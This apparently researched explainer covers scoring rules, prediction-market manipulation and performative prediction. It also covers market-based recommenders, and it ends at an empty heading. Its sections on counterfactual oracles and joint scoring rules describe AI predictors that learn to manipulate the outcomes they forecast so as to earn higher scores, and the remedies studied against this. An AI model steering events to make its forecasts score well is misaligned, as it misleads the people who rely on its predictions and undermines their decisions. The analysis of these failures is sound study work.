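# How forecasters and traders can change the outcomes they are paid to predict, in prediction markets and recommender systems

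## How predictions are paid for, and three ways to game the payment

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay depending on whether a stated event happens, such as a candidate winning an election, a central bank cutting its interest rate, or a song topping a chart. Economists value these markets mainly for gathering scattered information, because a person who knows something the price does not yet reflect can earn money by trading on it. A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, songs, posts or products to show each user of a website or app. Both reward a predictor (a trader in a market, usually a program in a recommender) according to what happens later, which the predictor can sometimes influence.

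Trading volume on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading prediction markets, rose from $2 billion in July 2025 to $53 billion in July 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026).

### Event contracts and settlement

Traders in prediction markets buy and sell event contracts, which usually pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a software company runs a market for its staff on whether version 5 of its product will ship by 30 June, and the contract costs 40 cents. An employee who buys 100 contracts for $40 receives $100 if the product ships on time, a $60 profit, and loses her $40 if it is late. Someone who thinks the chance is 55% expects the 100 contracts to pay $55 on average, so they have a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it is 30% has a reason to sell, which pushes the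 price down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, which is why people read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance.

Traders sell through a second contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen. Under the rules of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running market on US elections, a trader pays $1 for one contract of each kind and can then sell either. Exactly one of the pair will pay, so the two prices must add up to $1. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, built their model of a company market on these rules. The price in their model equals a sensible average of the traders' beliefs only under a convenient assumption about the traders' attitude to risk, and they expected some bias otherwise. Prediction markets have still forecast fairly well in practice. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, reported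 that the Iowa market was more accurate than major opinion polls in about three quarters of some 600 comparisons, and that internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight.

Settlement is the decision on how a contract pays out. The contract's rules name a settlement source, which is the chart, sensor, price feed, report or panel that determines the payout. For the company market, it might be the public page that lists new releases. Someone may be able to change that page without changing the event it records. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) describe traders' lack of control over the event as a desirable feature of the established contracts, those on elections, policy decisions and sport. Most of the theory of how to pay forecasters also assumes that they can't control the event.

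### Paying a single forecaster

A market needs people on both sides of a trade. If one employee knows how the release is going and her colleagues know they are uninformed, nobody will trade with her, and the market price won't reflect what she knows. A sponsor can instead pay her directly by a scoring rule, a formula agreed beforehand that calculates her payment from the probability she reports and the actual result. Under a proper scoring rule, she earns the most on average by reporting her honest probability, provided she cannot affect the event.

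The squared-error rule, which Brier introduced in 1950, shows how this works. The sponsor offers a fee of $1 and deducts (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is p expects a deduction of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals p, so an honest report has the lowest average cost. With a belief of 70%, an honest report costs 21 cents on average, a report of 90% costs 25 cents and a report of 100% costs 30 cents. Many reasonable-looking formulas don't favor honesty in this way. If the sponsor deducted the absolute difference between r and y, the honest report would cost 42 cents on average and a report of 100% would cost only 30.

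The leftover term, p(1 − p), measures how uncertain the event is. No report can reduce it, but a forecaster who can make the event nearly certain removes almost the whole deduction. McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that forecasters cannot do this, and most later work on scoring rules has made the same assumption, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that when the forecast itself can influence the event, the report that scores best is generally not the honest one.

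### The logarithmic market scoring rule

A scoring rule can elicit one person's opinion, but it provides no way to combine the opinions of several people. The economist Robin Hanson addressed this by letting many people share one rule. In his scheme, described in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), a sponsor posts an opening probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with a new one at any time. Each person receives the score of their own report minus the score of the report they replaced. Nobody can change the earlier report, so subtracting its score doesn't change the incentive to be honest.

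The logarithmic version scores a report by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A trader who moves the price from p0 to p1 therefore earns

b ln(p1/p0) if the event happens, and

b ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) if it does not,

where b is a scale that the sponsor chooses. Take b = $100, a current price of 50 cents, and a trader who believes the chance is 80%. Moving the price to 80 cents earns her $47.00 if she is right and loses $91.63 if she is wrong, which by her own lights is an average gain of $19.27. If she stopped at 70 cents she would expect $16.70, and if she overshot to 90 cents she would expect $14.83.

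A trader can use the logarithmic rule without calculating any logarithms, because it can be run as an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and raises its price as it sells. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) gives the pricing formula. With q₁ contracts outstanding on the event and q₂ against it, the price of a contract on the event is e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)). If b = 100, moving the price from 50 to 80 cents means buying about 139 contracts for a total of $91.63. If the event happens, the contracts pay $138.63, and the trader makes a profit of $47.00, the same amount the scoring formula gives.

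All the intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor owes only the difference between the last report's score and the first's. If the market starts at 50%, the sponsor owes at most b ln 2, or $69.31 in the example, however many people trade. A larger b increases the subsidy and makes the price harder to move. With b = $1,000, the same move costs $916.

### The recommender loop

A recommender system also makes forecasts, even when no money is involved. It estimates the chance that a given user will click each item, listen to it or rate it highly. It then shows the items with the best estimates and logs what the user does. Each logged action (a click, a stream, a rating, a vote, a purchase) is a user-action signal. Training converts these signals into reward, a number that the learning algorithm adjusts itself to increase. A click might count as 1 and a display without a click as 0. The updated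 algorithm then makes the next round of estimates.

A recommender, unlike a weather forecaster, affects the outcomes it predicts, because users can click only on what it shows them. Their clicks then determine what it shows next. Suppose a system offers each of two songs to ten listeners, and each listener has a 10% chance of playing the song offered. Each song has about a 35% chance of getting no plays. If one song gets none and the other gets at least one, and the system always shows the current leader, it will never show the first song again and so can't collect the evidence that would correct its mistake. Engineers often reserve some displays for untested items for this reason.

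People who make content also respond to the algorithm. In *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, a set of lecture notes for a forecasting course, Shah and Steinhardt point out that an author who wants the algorithm to recommend a post should write whatever draws the most engagement. They add that controversial and hateful posts tend to do this, and that their success encourages authors to write more of them. This is an illustration without measurements, but the incentive is clear.

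User-action signals can also settle event contracts. A chart of Spotify streams, for instance, can determine who wins a bet on the most-played song. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, an article on the blog of the security company Castle, explains that a trader with no connection to the artist or the platform may profit from inflating a count with bots, and that the platform may not know the market exists.

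### Three routes to an unearned payoff

A trader with no special insight into whether version 5 will ship can still make money from the contract by manipulating its price, influencing whether version 5 ships, or altering the record used to settle it.

Price manipulation is trading or speaking to move a contract's price away from what the evidence supports. For example, an employee buys at 40 cents, spreads a rumour that testing has finished, and sells at 55 cents to colleagues who believed it. She leaves the market before settlement, and the release date does not change. Ottaviani and Sørensen use the term for a slightly different motive, where a trader wants a manager to base a decision on the false price. Such a trader may be willing to lose money in the market itself.

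Outcome manipulation is changing the event to profit from a forecast or position. Here the employee holds contracts that pay if the product is late, and she withholds a bug report until July. The settlement source correctly records that the product is late, so anyone who later checks the market's accuracy will find nothing wrong. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for payment rules that would not reward harmful acts, and their examples included sabotage of a product release and a market on terrorist attacks.

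Settlement manipulation means changing the figure or verdict used to settle a contract, whether or not the underlying event changes. For example, the employee might persuade whoever maintains the release page to post an unfinished build as "version 5" on 30 June, so that the contract pays out even though the real version 5 has not been released.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, separates the same three kinds of conduct because a defence against one may not work against another. For example, a price index that resists brief distortions does not reduce the motive to bribe a participant in the event. Sometimes the event and the record of it are the same thing, as when a contract pays out on which song tops a streaming chart, and fake streams then change both. In recommender systems, bots can falsify the record by clicking,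 and the system itself can change the event by changing what people want to click.

### When influence pays

Suppose a trader holds q contracts, and some action would raise the chance that they pay from a to b at a cost of c dollars. (This b is a probability and has nothing to do with the market maker's scale.) The contracts are worth qa on average without the action and qb with it, so the action is worth

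q(b − a) − c.

Suppose an engineer holds contracts that each pay $1 if a release is late. By holding up the release, she could raise the chance of lateness from 60% to 90%, which would add 30 cents to the expected payout of each contract. She values the effort and the risk to her job at $3,000, however many contracts she holds. With 1,000 contracts, she would gain $300 on average from the delay and be $2,700 worse off overall. With 10,000 she would break even, and with 100,000 she would come out $27,000 ahead. The price she paid for the contracts doesn't affect this calculation, because she has spent that money either way.

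For this reason, small markets are fairly safe from influence that is expensive to carry out. In 2003 DARPA, the US defence research agency, proposed a market on geopolitical events, with a sample contract on the assassination of Yasser Arafat. Shah and Steinhardt observe that nobody would have found the killing worthwhile for the perhaps $300 to be made, although public outrage ended the project anyway. The logarithmic market maker also limits what traders can gain. With b = $100 and an opening price of 50 cents, all the traders together cannot take more than $69.31 from the sponsor, whatever they do to the event. On an exchange, the money comes from other traders, so the limit is the amount they are willing to stake.

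The cost c may depend on the position q. Nechepurenko divides it into the direct cost of the action, the expected penalty, and the losses a trader suffers by driving up the price while buying. A large holding attracts attention, so the expected penalty can grow with q. A cap on positions may keep traders in the range where influence loses money, but borrowing does the opposite because it increases q while a bribe costs the same. If other traders expect the engineer to cause a delay, they will bid the contract on lateness up to 90 cents before she can buy, and her plan will no longer cover its cost. If she bought earlier, the formula still applies.

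In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, everyone who bets on a project's success works to help it, and everyone who bets against it works to hinder it, each at their own expense. Much of this effort cancels out and is wasted, but not all of it. If two traders are equally cautious, the one whose own estimate is nearer to 50% pushes harder, because the same effort shifts a middling probability further than an extreme one (a push that lifts 50% to 62% lifts 10% only to about 15%). The net effect is to move the event's probability toward 50%. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved this mathematically but left it to others to measure how much such manipulation occurs.

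Thin trading makes prices cheaper to manipulate but gives traders less reason to manipulate outcomes. Users traded on around 34,000 election-related markets in 2026, many of which attracted little money, according to Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026). A small sum can shift the price in such a market, but a trader who can buy only a few hundred contracts has little financial reason to tamper with an election.

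### Knowing and controlling

A tester trades on early knowledge if she learns on 20 June that the release has slipped and buys contracts on lateness before the announcement. People usually call this insider trading if she had a duty to keep the news secret. The colleagues who sold to her lose money, but the release would have been late whether or not she traded, and her purchases bring the price closer to the truth. Nechepurenko therefore treats informed trading as a fourth category, separate from manipulation, and adds that its legality depends on the trader's duties, the source of the information, and the rules of the market and jurisdiction.

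The engineer who causes the delay leaves nearly the same trading record as the tester. She buys before the news, and the price moves toward what later happens. The difference is that the product would have shipped on time if she had held no contracts. Trading records alone cannot show this, so an investigator also needs to know who had access to the work, what they wrote to one another, and whether the decision to delay came before or after the purchase. Some cases fall in between. An executive who decides on a delay for good business reasons and then buys contracts has not yet changed anything for profit, but she would now lose money by changing her mind.

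The people who know most about an outcome often also have the most influence over it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who knows more than the public about a coming vote and can also affect it. In the paper's model, two people each receive a private hint, trade one after the other with a market scoring rule, and then cast votes whose average decides what the contract pays. If the first trader has pushed the price above 50%, she always votes yes, whatever her hint suggested. If the second person will probably not trade, she sets the price at her honest estimate, and onlookers learn something from it. If he probably will trade, the two end up colluding without communicating. Under the logarithmic rule, she leaves the price at 80% or 20%, he moves it the rest of the way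 to 100% or 0%, and both vote for the result they have bet on. The closing price then matches the outcome perfectly because the traders chose the outcome to fit their bets.

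## When the forecast itself changes the event

A forecaster can change an event without trading or voting, because people act on forecasts. In an example from Shah and Steinhardt, forecasters call a primary candidate uncompetitive, and her supporters vote for someone else to avoid wasting their votes, which helps make the forecast true. A forecast can also make the predicted event less likely. If someone who knows of a plot to steal a famous diamond bets heavily on the theft, the market price may jump, the museum may post more guards, and the bet may lose. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that change the probability of what they forecast.

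### A worked example

Suppose a newspaper pays a forecaster $1 minus the squared error (r − y)² for the probability r that a candidate will win, and then publishes the number. Readers react to it, so that the candidate's actual chance becomes

p = 0.2 + 0.5r.

Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of winning if a newspaper prints a forecast of 0%, and a 70% chance if it prints 100%. If her chance rises linearly between these points, a printed forecast of r gives her a chance of 0.2 + 0.5r. The only forecast that is accurate once readers have seen it is 40%, the solution of r = 0.2 + 0.5r.

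The forecaster's average deduction is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², or p(1 − 2r) + r². Putting in the formula for p gives

(0.2 + 0.5r)(1 − 2r) + r² = 0.2 + 0.1r.

The deduction rises steadily with r, so a report of 0% pays the most, even though the candidate then has a 20% chance. As before, the deduction is the sum of (r − p)² for inaccuracy and p(1 − p) for the uncertainty of the event.

| Report | Actual chance | Cost of inaccuracy | Cost of uncertainty | Total deduction |
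|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4 cents | 16 cents | 20 cents |
| 20% | 30% | 1 cent | 21 cents | 22 cents |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 24 cents | 24 cents |
| 100% | 70% | 9 cents | 21 cents | 30 cents |

Reporting 0% loses the forecaster 4 cents for inaccuracy but saves 8 cents because the result has become easier to predict. It also halves the candidate's chance compared with an accurate forecast, so the forecaster has manipulated the outcome through the forecast alone.

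Perdomo and colleagues stated the problem for machine learning, where the forecaster is a model with adjustable settings θ. The data Z come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on those settings, and the model's loss on one case is ℓ(Z; θ). Settings are performatively optimal if they have the lowest average loss when each choice of settings is scored on the data it produces. Settings are performatively stable if, on the data they produce, no other settings would have a lower average loss. In the newspaper example, 0% is performatively optimal and 40% is performatively stable.

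### One accurate forecast, several or none

A forecast that remains accurate after people have reacted to it is a fixed point. If the event's probability changes continuously with the forecast, at least one fixed point exists. There is exactly one if any change in the forecast changes the probability by at most a constant fraction, below 1, of that amount.

When people react more strongly to a forecast, several different forecasts may each be accurate if published. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability r of a run on a bank. Depositors' reactions make the actual probability r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The squared-error rule deducts an average of 9 cents for either 10% or 90%, although the bank is probably safe under the first forecast and probably ruined under the second. A forecaster willing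 to be slightly inaccurate can earn more by reporting 100%, because a run then follows with probability 94.6% and the average deduction falls to 5.4 cents.

If behaviour changes suddenly at some threshold, there may be no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, extra care cuts the risk from 90% to 20%. A forecast above 70% therefore lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or less leaves it at 90%, so no forecast can be right. Under squared error, the forecaster does best by reporting exactly 70%, at an average cost of 13 cents, because that is the closest report to 90% that doesn't trigger the care that would save most of these patients.

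### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule removes the problem in general. For any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, people could react in a way that makes another report score higher, even when the reactions dampen the forecast's influence and the fixed point is unique. They also showed that if smooth reactions are drawn at random from a broad family, the highest-scoring report has zero probability of being such a fixed point.

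They also bounded the error. Let L be the most that the event's chance can change per unit change in the report, and let G(p) be the average payment to an honest forecaster when the chance is p. For a yes-or-no event, the best-paid report r misses the true chance by at most

L × |G′(r)| / G″(r).

The slope G′ measures how much the forecaster gains when the event's chance moves, and the curvature G″ measures how sharply the rule penalizes misreporting. For squared error, the ratio is the distance of r from 50%. In the newspaper example, the bound is 25 percentage points and the actual miss is 20. If readers reacted less, making the chance 0.32 + 0.2r, the fixed point would still be 40%. The best-paid report would be 36.7% and the actual chance 39.3%, a miss of 2.7 points, which is exactly the bound. When L is below 1, the report can also be no farther from the fixed point than the bound divided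 by 1 − L.

For yes-or-no events, an organiser who knows L can make the error as small as they like with an exponential rule, such as one that pays e^(Kr) × (1 + K(y − r)) for some large constant K. In the newspaper example, the best-paid report is then 0.4 + 1/K, so with K = 50 the forecaster reports 42% and the candidate's chance is 41%. But this makes the stakes very uneven. With K = 50, a small misreport costs the forecaster about 4,000 times as much when the chance is near two thirds as when it is near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with a comparably tight guarantee has this defect. If there are several fixed points, the forecaster also still has a financial reason to prefer one to another.

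This remedy fails with three or more outcomes, and the best guaranteed limit on the forecast's error shrinks only in proportion to the forecaster's influence. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the best-paid report and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to assigning about 7 percentage points to the wrong outcome. The reactions were simple and linear, so this figure is a rough indication of size and not an estimate for any real forecast. In a model where the user can audit the expert, Chan (2022, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*) also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it.

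A forecaster that ignores its own influence has no such motive. Suppose a program publishes a probability of a bank run, observes how often runs follow, publishes that frequency next time, and repeats. In the bank example, it settles at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that several such procedures lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. A prediction market in which every trader is small also ends up close to a fixed point, since no trader can move the price far enough to profit from the effect on the event. The forecasts are accurate, but which fixed point they reach may depend on accidents such as the starting forecast. Hudson adds that a program could still come to exploit its influence, for instance if it searches for the forecast with the highest expected score, or if competition preserves the programs that score best.

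### Forecasters who can also act

An employee who forecasts whether a product will be released on time can also affect when it is released. If the company pays her up to a dollar by the squared-error rule and the release has a 50% chance of being on time, an honest report earns her 75 cents, but guaranteeing a delay and reporting 0% earns her the full dollar. Guaranteeing an on-time release and reporting 100% would pay the same, but it is usually harder.

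In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) call a payment scheme principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to act against the organiser (the principal). They identify all the proper scoring rules that meet this condition. For a single forecaster and a yes-or-no event that the organiser wants to happen, the condition requires that an honest forecaster's average pay never falls as the event becomes more likely.

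The squared-error rule violates this condition, but adding a bonus can fix this. Suppose the company adds $1 to the employee's pay if the product ships on time. The bonus doesn't depend on her report, so she still earns the most on average by reporting honestly. Her average pay at probability p is 1 − p(1 − p) + p, or 1 + p², which rises with p. At a 50% chance, she expects $1.25. Sabotaging the release would reduce this to $1, and ensuring an on-time release would raise it to $2.

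The expense grows with the number of forecasters. Hanson's scheme subtracts the previous report's score, so a bonus built into the scoring rule would cancel out, and the organiser has to pay every forecaster a separate bonus instead. Without these bonuses, under squared-error scoring and an opening forecast of 50%, the organiser owes at most 25 cents in total, however many people take part. To ensure that none of 100 employees could gain from a delay, whatever the previous forecast was, the company would have to promise each of them $2 for an on-time release, up to $200 in all. Shi and colleagues proved that, with n forecasters, any principal-aligned scheme must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as a scheme without the safeguard. They found a similar cost when the organiser's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters' possible actions are restricted.

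An ordinary exchange cannot adopt the remedy by redesigning its contracts, because somebody always owns the ones that pay if the product is late.

A company's existing pay may supply the necessary incentive. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, modelled two employees who work on a project and also bet on it. Each week, both choose high or low effort and then report a probability to a market that uses squared-error scoring. The project's chance of success depends on how often each employee has worked hard, weighted by that employee's importance to the project. High effort brings an immediate net cost or reward, whereas earlier models treated every action as equally costly.

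Both employees work hard and report honestly when high effort brings a reward within a certain range. When it brings a cost within a certain range, they slack, as they would have without the market, but still report honestly. When effort doesn't affect their pay, they may slack and misreport. Di and colleagues proved this for two rounds and then for four. The result fits the earlier calculation of when influencing the outcome is profitable, but it is weaker evidence about a real office. Each employee in the model assumes that the other is thinking only about the current trade, which excludes much of the bluffing that experienced traders might attempt. A manager who notices slacking only months later would also deter it less.

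### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Another way to remove the forecast's influence is to hide any forecast that will be rewarded. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, and called the design a counterfactual oracle. On rare, random occasions, called erasures, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the result and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward, and the operators switch it off before anyone reads the answer. Because the oracle can't know in advance whether an erasure will happen, it maximizes its expected reward by always giving the forecast that would be accurate if nobody read it.

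The incentive is sound, but the published forecasts may be wrong. Suppose the candidate in the newspaper example has a 20% chance if no forecast appears. A counterfactual oracle reports 20%, the newspaper prints it, and her chance becomes 30%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts influenced investors and customers, so a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without publicity earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but never on published ones. The self-consistent forecast for that company was 10.5, which the network had no incentive to give.

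*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can then prove wrong by preventing the harm. A counterfactual oracle tells them what would happen if they did not act on its answer. This prediction is less useful to a bank's depositors, who want to know the risk after everyone has read the news.

The design also depends on what people do when an answer is erased. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they must sometimes try it without seeing the answer, because otherwise the automatic system has no outcome to score the answer against. If they respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict the effect of the second's answer, which brings back the influence that the erasure was meant to remove. The automatic scoring must also be safe from manipulation. Erasures also waste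 forecasts. If only one forecast in a hundred is scored, a program learns from 1% of its answers, and an organiser must multiply the payments by 100 to keep the same average incentive. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes that the oracle simulate erasures in a planning model instead of having real ones, so the result depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads the answer.

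Human forecasters are a further problem because, unlike software, they can't be switched off after they report. An engineer whose forecast is sealed can still delay the product, and a columnist can leak the forecast.

### Conditional forecasts and relative pay

The intensive-care unit could ask for two forecasts instead of one: the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it. If a forecast affects patients only through the choice of care, the correct answers are 20% with extra care and 90% without it, whatever the forecaster says, and the problem of the missing fixed point disappears. Boeken and colleagues proved that, if we know only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast cannot affect the outcome in any other way. A forecast that frightened patients or changed how nurses treated them would violate this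 condition.

A correct answer now exists, but a single forecaster still has a reason to lie. If she reports honestly, the hospital provides extra care, and she loses 16 cents on average because the outcome is still uncertain. If she claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, the hospital withholds it, her forecast of 90% without it is accurate, and she loses 9 cents on average. Nobody can check the false forecast, because the hospital never provides the extra care. Markets have the same weakness when decision makers use their prices to choose an action.

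One solution is to give the forecaster a stake in the decision. Boeken and colleagues show that paying the forecaster based on the decision-maker's benefit can reward honesty if the organiser adds a suitably scaled proper score. In the hospital example, lying saves the forecaster 7 cents but lowers the survival rate from 80% to 10%, so any bonus above 10 cents per survivor makes the lie unprofitable. This resembles the bonus for an on-time release, and it also requires the organiser to put a value on the outcomes, which is easy for survival but difficult for a policy with many effects.

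Hudson's joint scoring rules avoid the need for such a valuation by making forecasters compete. Each receives their own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters and squared-error scoring, the first expects

(r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)²,

where r₁ and r₂ are their forecasts for the action taken and p is the true chance. The term p(1 − p) has cancelled, because both forecasters face the same uncertainty. Steering the hospital toward a more predictable action therefore brings neither of them an advantage.

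Suppose both forecasters claim that the risk with extra care is 95%. In Hudson's main version, the hospital considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and then chooses the best action. If either forecaster instead reports the true 20%, the hospital provides the care and that forecaster can expect to win 56 cents from the other, so the shared lie is unstable. Hudson proved that with two or more forecasters the hospital always ends up choosing its preferred action and receiving honest forecasts for it. Hudson also proved that, among rules that do not build in preferences over particular outcomes, only zero-sum scoring of this kind can achieve this.

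The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. If one forecaster sincerely but wrongly believed that the risk without extra care was 5%, a hospital that always took the most favourable forecast would withhold the care. Averaging the two forecasts would give 47.5% without care and 20% with it, so the hospital would correctly provide the care. Hudson proved that averaging also works with two forecasters who know the truth, if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, averaging can fail unless the forecasters can coordinate or the decision-maker chooses partly at random. Forecasters have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that the decision-maker is sure to reject.

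Hudson's 2024 preprint of the paper describes tests in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Hudson trained some models on their own scores and included their influence on the decision in the training. These models became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but much worse at predicting the outcomes of the others, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped improving. Models trained on relative scores improved on both measures. Relative scoring also undid manipulation that a model had already learned. Having two slightly different predictions from the same model compete worked better than removing the incentive to manipulate. That result offers some reassurance about forecasters with different information, but the environment was artificial and Hudson had yet to test the method on real data.

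Relative pay is less safe when forecasters can influence the event. Suppose two employees both put the chance of an on-time release at 60%, and one of them can secretly guarantee a delay. Under ordinary squared-error pay, she saves 24 cents on average by sabotaging the release and reporting 0%. Under relative pay she gains 36 cents, because she also profits from her colleague's mistake. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* notes that pairing traders removes the motive to seek an easily predicted action but may leave other motives. For example, a forecaster who owns shares in the company that supplies the extra care could still gain more from a sale than she loses in the scoring.

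Boeken and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the reward for predictability without using a rival forecaster. The organiser penalises the forecaster by an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities, which leaves out the uncertainty of the event itself. For a yes-or-no event, the organiser can calculate this estimate from two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, under the same published forecast r. The product (r − y₁)(r − y₂) averages exactly (r − p)², where p is the true probability, so an accurate forecast has an average penalty of zero however predictable the event is. A hospital with many similar patients might be able to use such a rule, but a newspaper could not use this version to forecast an election, because the election happens only once.

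## Markets of recommending agents paid by clicks, ratings and verdicts

A website needs a forecast for each item it might show each user, and no single method forecasts best in all cases. Several designers have proposed having predictor agents, usually programs, compete to supply these forecasts and earn money or credit according to what users then do.

### An auction for space on the screen

Wei, Moreau and Jennings (2003), in *Recommender Systems*, designed a market that suggests further reading to someone browsing the web. Whenever the user opens a page, the system auctions the places in a sidebar. Each agent submits sealed bids for the pages it wants to suggest. The highest bidders get the places, in order of their bids, and pay what they bid. Losing bidders pay nothing. The user then chooses the suggestions she finds useful, and the agents that made them receive a reward. An agent therefore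 loses money if it bids high for poor suggestions, and rarely gets to show its good ones if it bids low for them.

In an earlier version, agents that won rewards at the start built up enough funds to keep outbidding the others, even when their suggestions were worse. The new design linked each reward to the user's opinion of the suggestion. Wei and colleagues proved that dividing a fixed sum in proportion to the user's ratings maximizes social welfare. But their measure of welfare already weights each agent's reward by those ratings, so the proof is little evidence that users are better off.

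Wei, Jennings and colleagues (2008), in *User Evaluation of a Market-Based Recommender System*, gave a more detailed formula. An agent whose suggestion the user chose receives

δ × Q × B − α × |A − P|,

where Q is the user's rating, B is the highest losing bid, P is the agent's own bid, and A is the average price so far for the place that matches the user's ranking of the suggestion. The operator sets the constants δ and α, with α above 1. Suppose both are 2, the rating is 3, the highest losing bid is 10 and the average price is 12. An agent that bid 12 receives 60 and makes a profit of 48. If it had bid 14, it would have made 42, and if it had bid 11, it would have made 47. The most profitable bid is therefore the average price for a suggestion of that quality, so prices come to reflect what users like.

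The agents have to find the average price by trial and error. An agent raises its bid if it fails to win a place and lowers it if it wins a place but no reward. After a reward, it changes its bid slightly and keeps moving it in the same direction as long as its profit rises.

The Southampton team first tested the market on simulated users with idealized interests and perfectly consistent choices, and it behaved as their theory predicted. They then tried a working version on 31 staff and research students from their department. Three agents competed for five places. One looked for pages similar to those the user had liked, one for pages that similar users had liked, and one for pages that matched the user's stated interests. The users rated every suggestion from 0 to 5.

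Of 2,180 suggestions, 32% received a 4 or a 5 and 15% received a 0. In 76% of the 436 rounds, the sidebar contained at least one highly rated page. In 66% of rounds, the first suggestion was as good as the best of the three agents' top suggestions. This is better than chance, but picking an agent at random would succeed at least a third of the time, and more often when ratings tied. The comparison also scored any agent with nothing on display as zero, which favored the market. For 24 of the 31 users, no agent dominated the sidebar, so the old problem of rich agents shutting out the rest had not returned.

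The trial did not test resistance to gaming, because the researchers wrote all three agents and paid them in a currency that existed only inside the system. Wei and colleagues based the reward on the highest losing bid because they thought agents could neither see nor control it, which would make collusion harder. But the trial's three agents each submitted five bids for five places, so the highest losing bid always belonged to one of them. In the example above, raising that bid from 10 to 11 would add 6 to the reward and cost nothing, as long as the bid still lost. The agents could also agree to double all their bids. Once the average prices caught up, any profits would double too, and an operator paying real money would have to fund them. The 2008 paper named full deployment as the next step.

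### Outside forecasters for advertisements

*Real-time Prediction Market* (Rangarajan, Pennock and colleagues, 2014), a US patent application that Microsoft filed in June 2013, describes a similar market for online advertisements. When a user opens a page, the market sends the candidate advertisements to agents run by outside companies, along with details such as the user's device and location. Each agent uses private data to estimate the chance that the user will click, and can attach a wager to its estimate. It may give different estimates for different positions on the page, or ignore some advertisements.

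The market combines the estimates, giving more weight to agents with better records, and chooses an advertisement. If one advertiser offers $1 per click and the combined estimate of the chance of a click is 3%, showing its advertisement is worth 3 cents on average. If another offers 50 cents and the estimate is 10%, showing its advertisement is worth 5 cents, so the market would choose the second. Once it is known whether the user clicked, the market pays the companies whose agents forecast well and may fine the others. If it shows no advertisement, nobody gains or loses.

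The application presents this as a better way to buy information about users. Publishers usually sign long contracts for data whose value they can't judge. In the proposed market, the company that collected the data keeps them, and the publisher pays only for accurate forecasts. The money can come from the less accurate agents or from a subsidy. The same method could choose films, songs, products or search results. Rangarajan and colleagues did not specify a payment formula or discuss how agents might manipulate one. The application is not evidence that Microsoft built the market.

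Seer, a prediction-market project, has a similar idea for social networks, which is also only a proposal. In Seer's *AI Markets*, AI programs would submit posts, each with less than a cent to fund a market on whether a particular user will like the post. Other programs would trade, the user would see the post with the highest price, and the system would cancel the other markets. If she liked the post, the programs that bet on it would profit, and the one that submitted it would receive a small reward. Seer suggests similar markets on star ratings, purchases, dating matches and reactions to chatbots.

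Researchers have begun to study markets in which a program acts for the user. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) models such a market, in which the program sends the user's request to several shopping platforms, compares their suggestions and gives her a shortlist. The platforms compete for places on the list, much as the agents in Southampton competed for places in the sidebar.

### The same item at the top and bottom of a page

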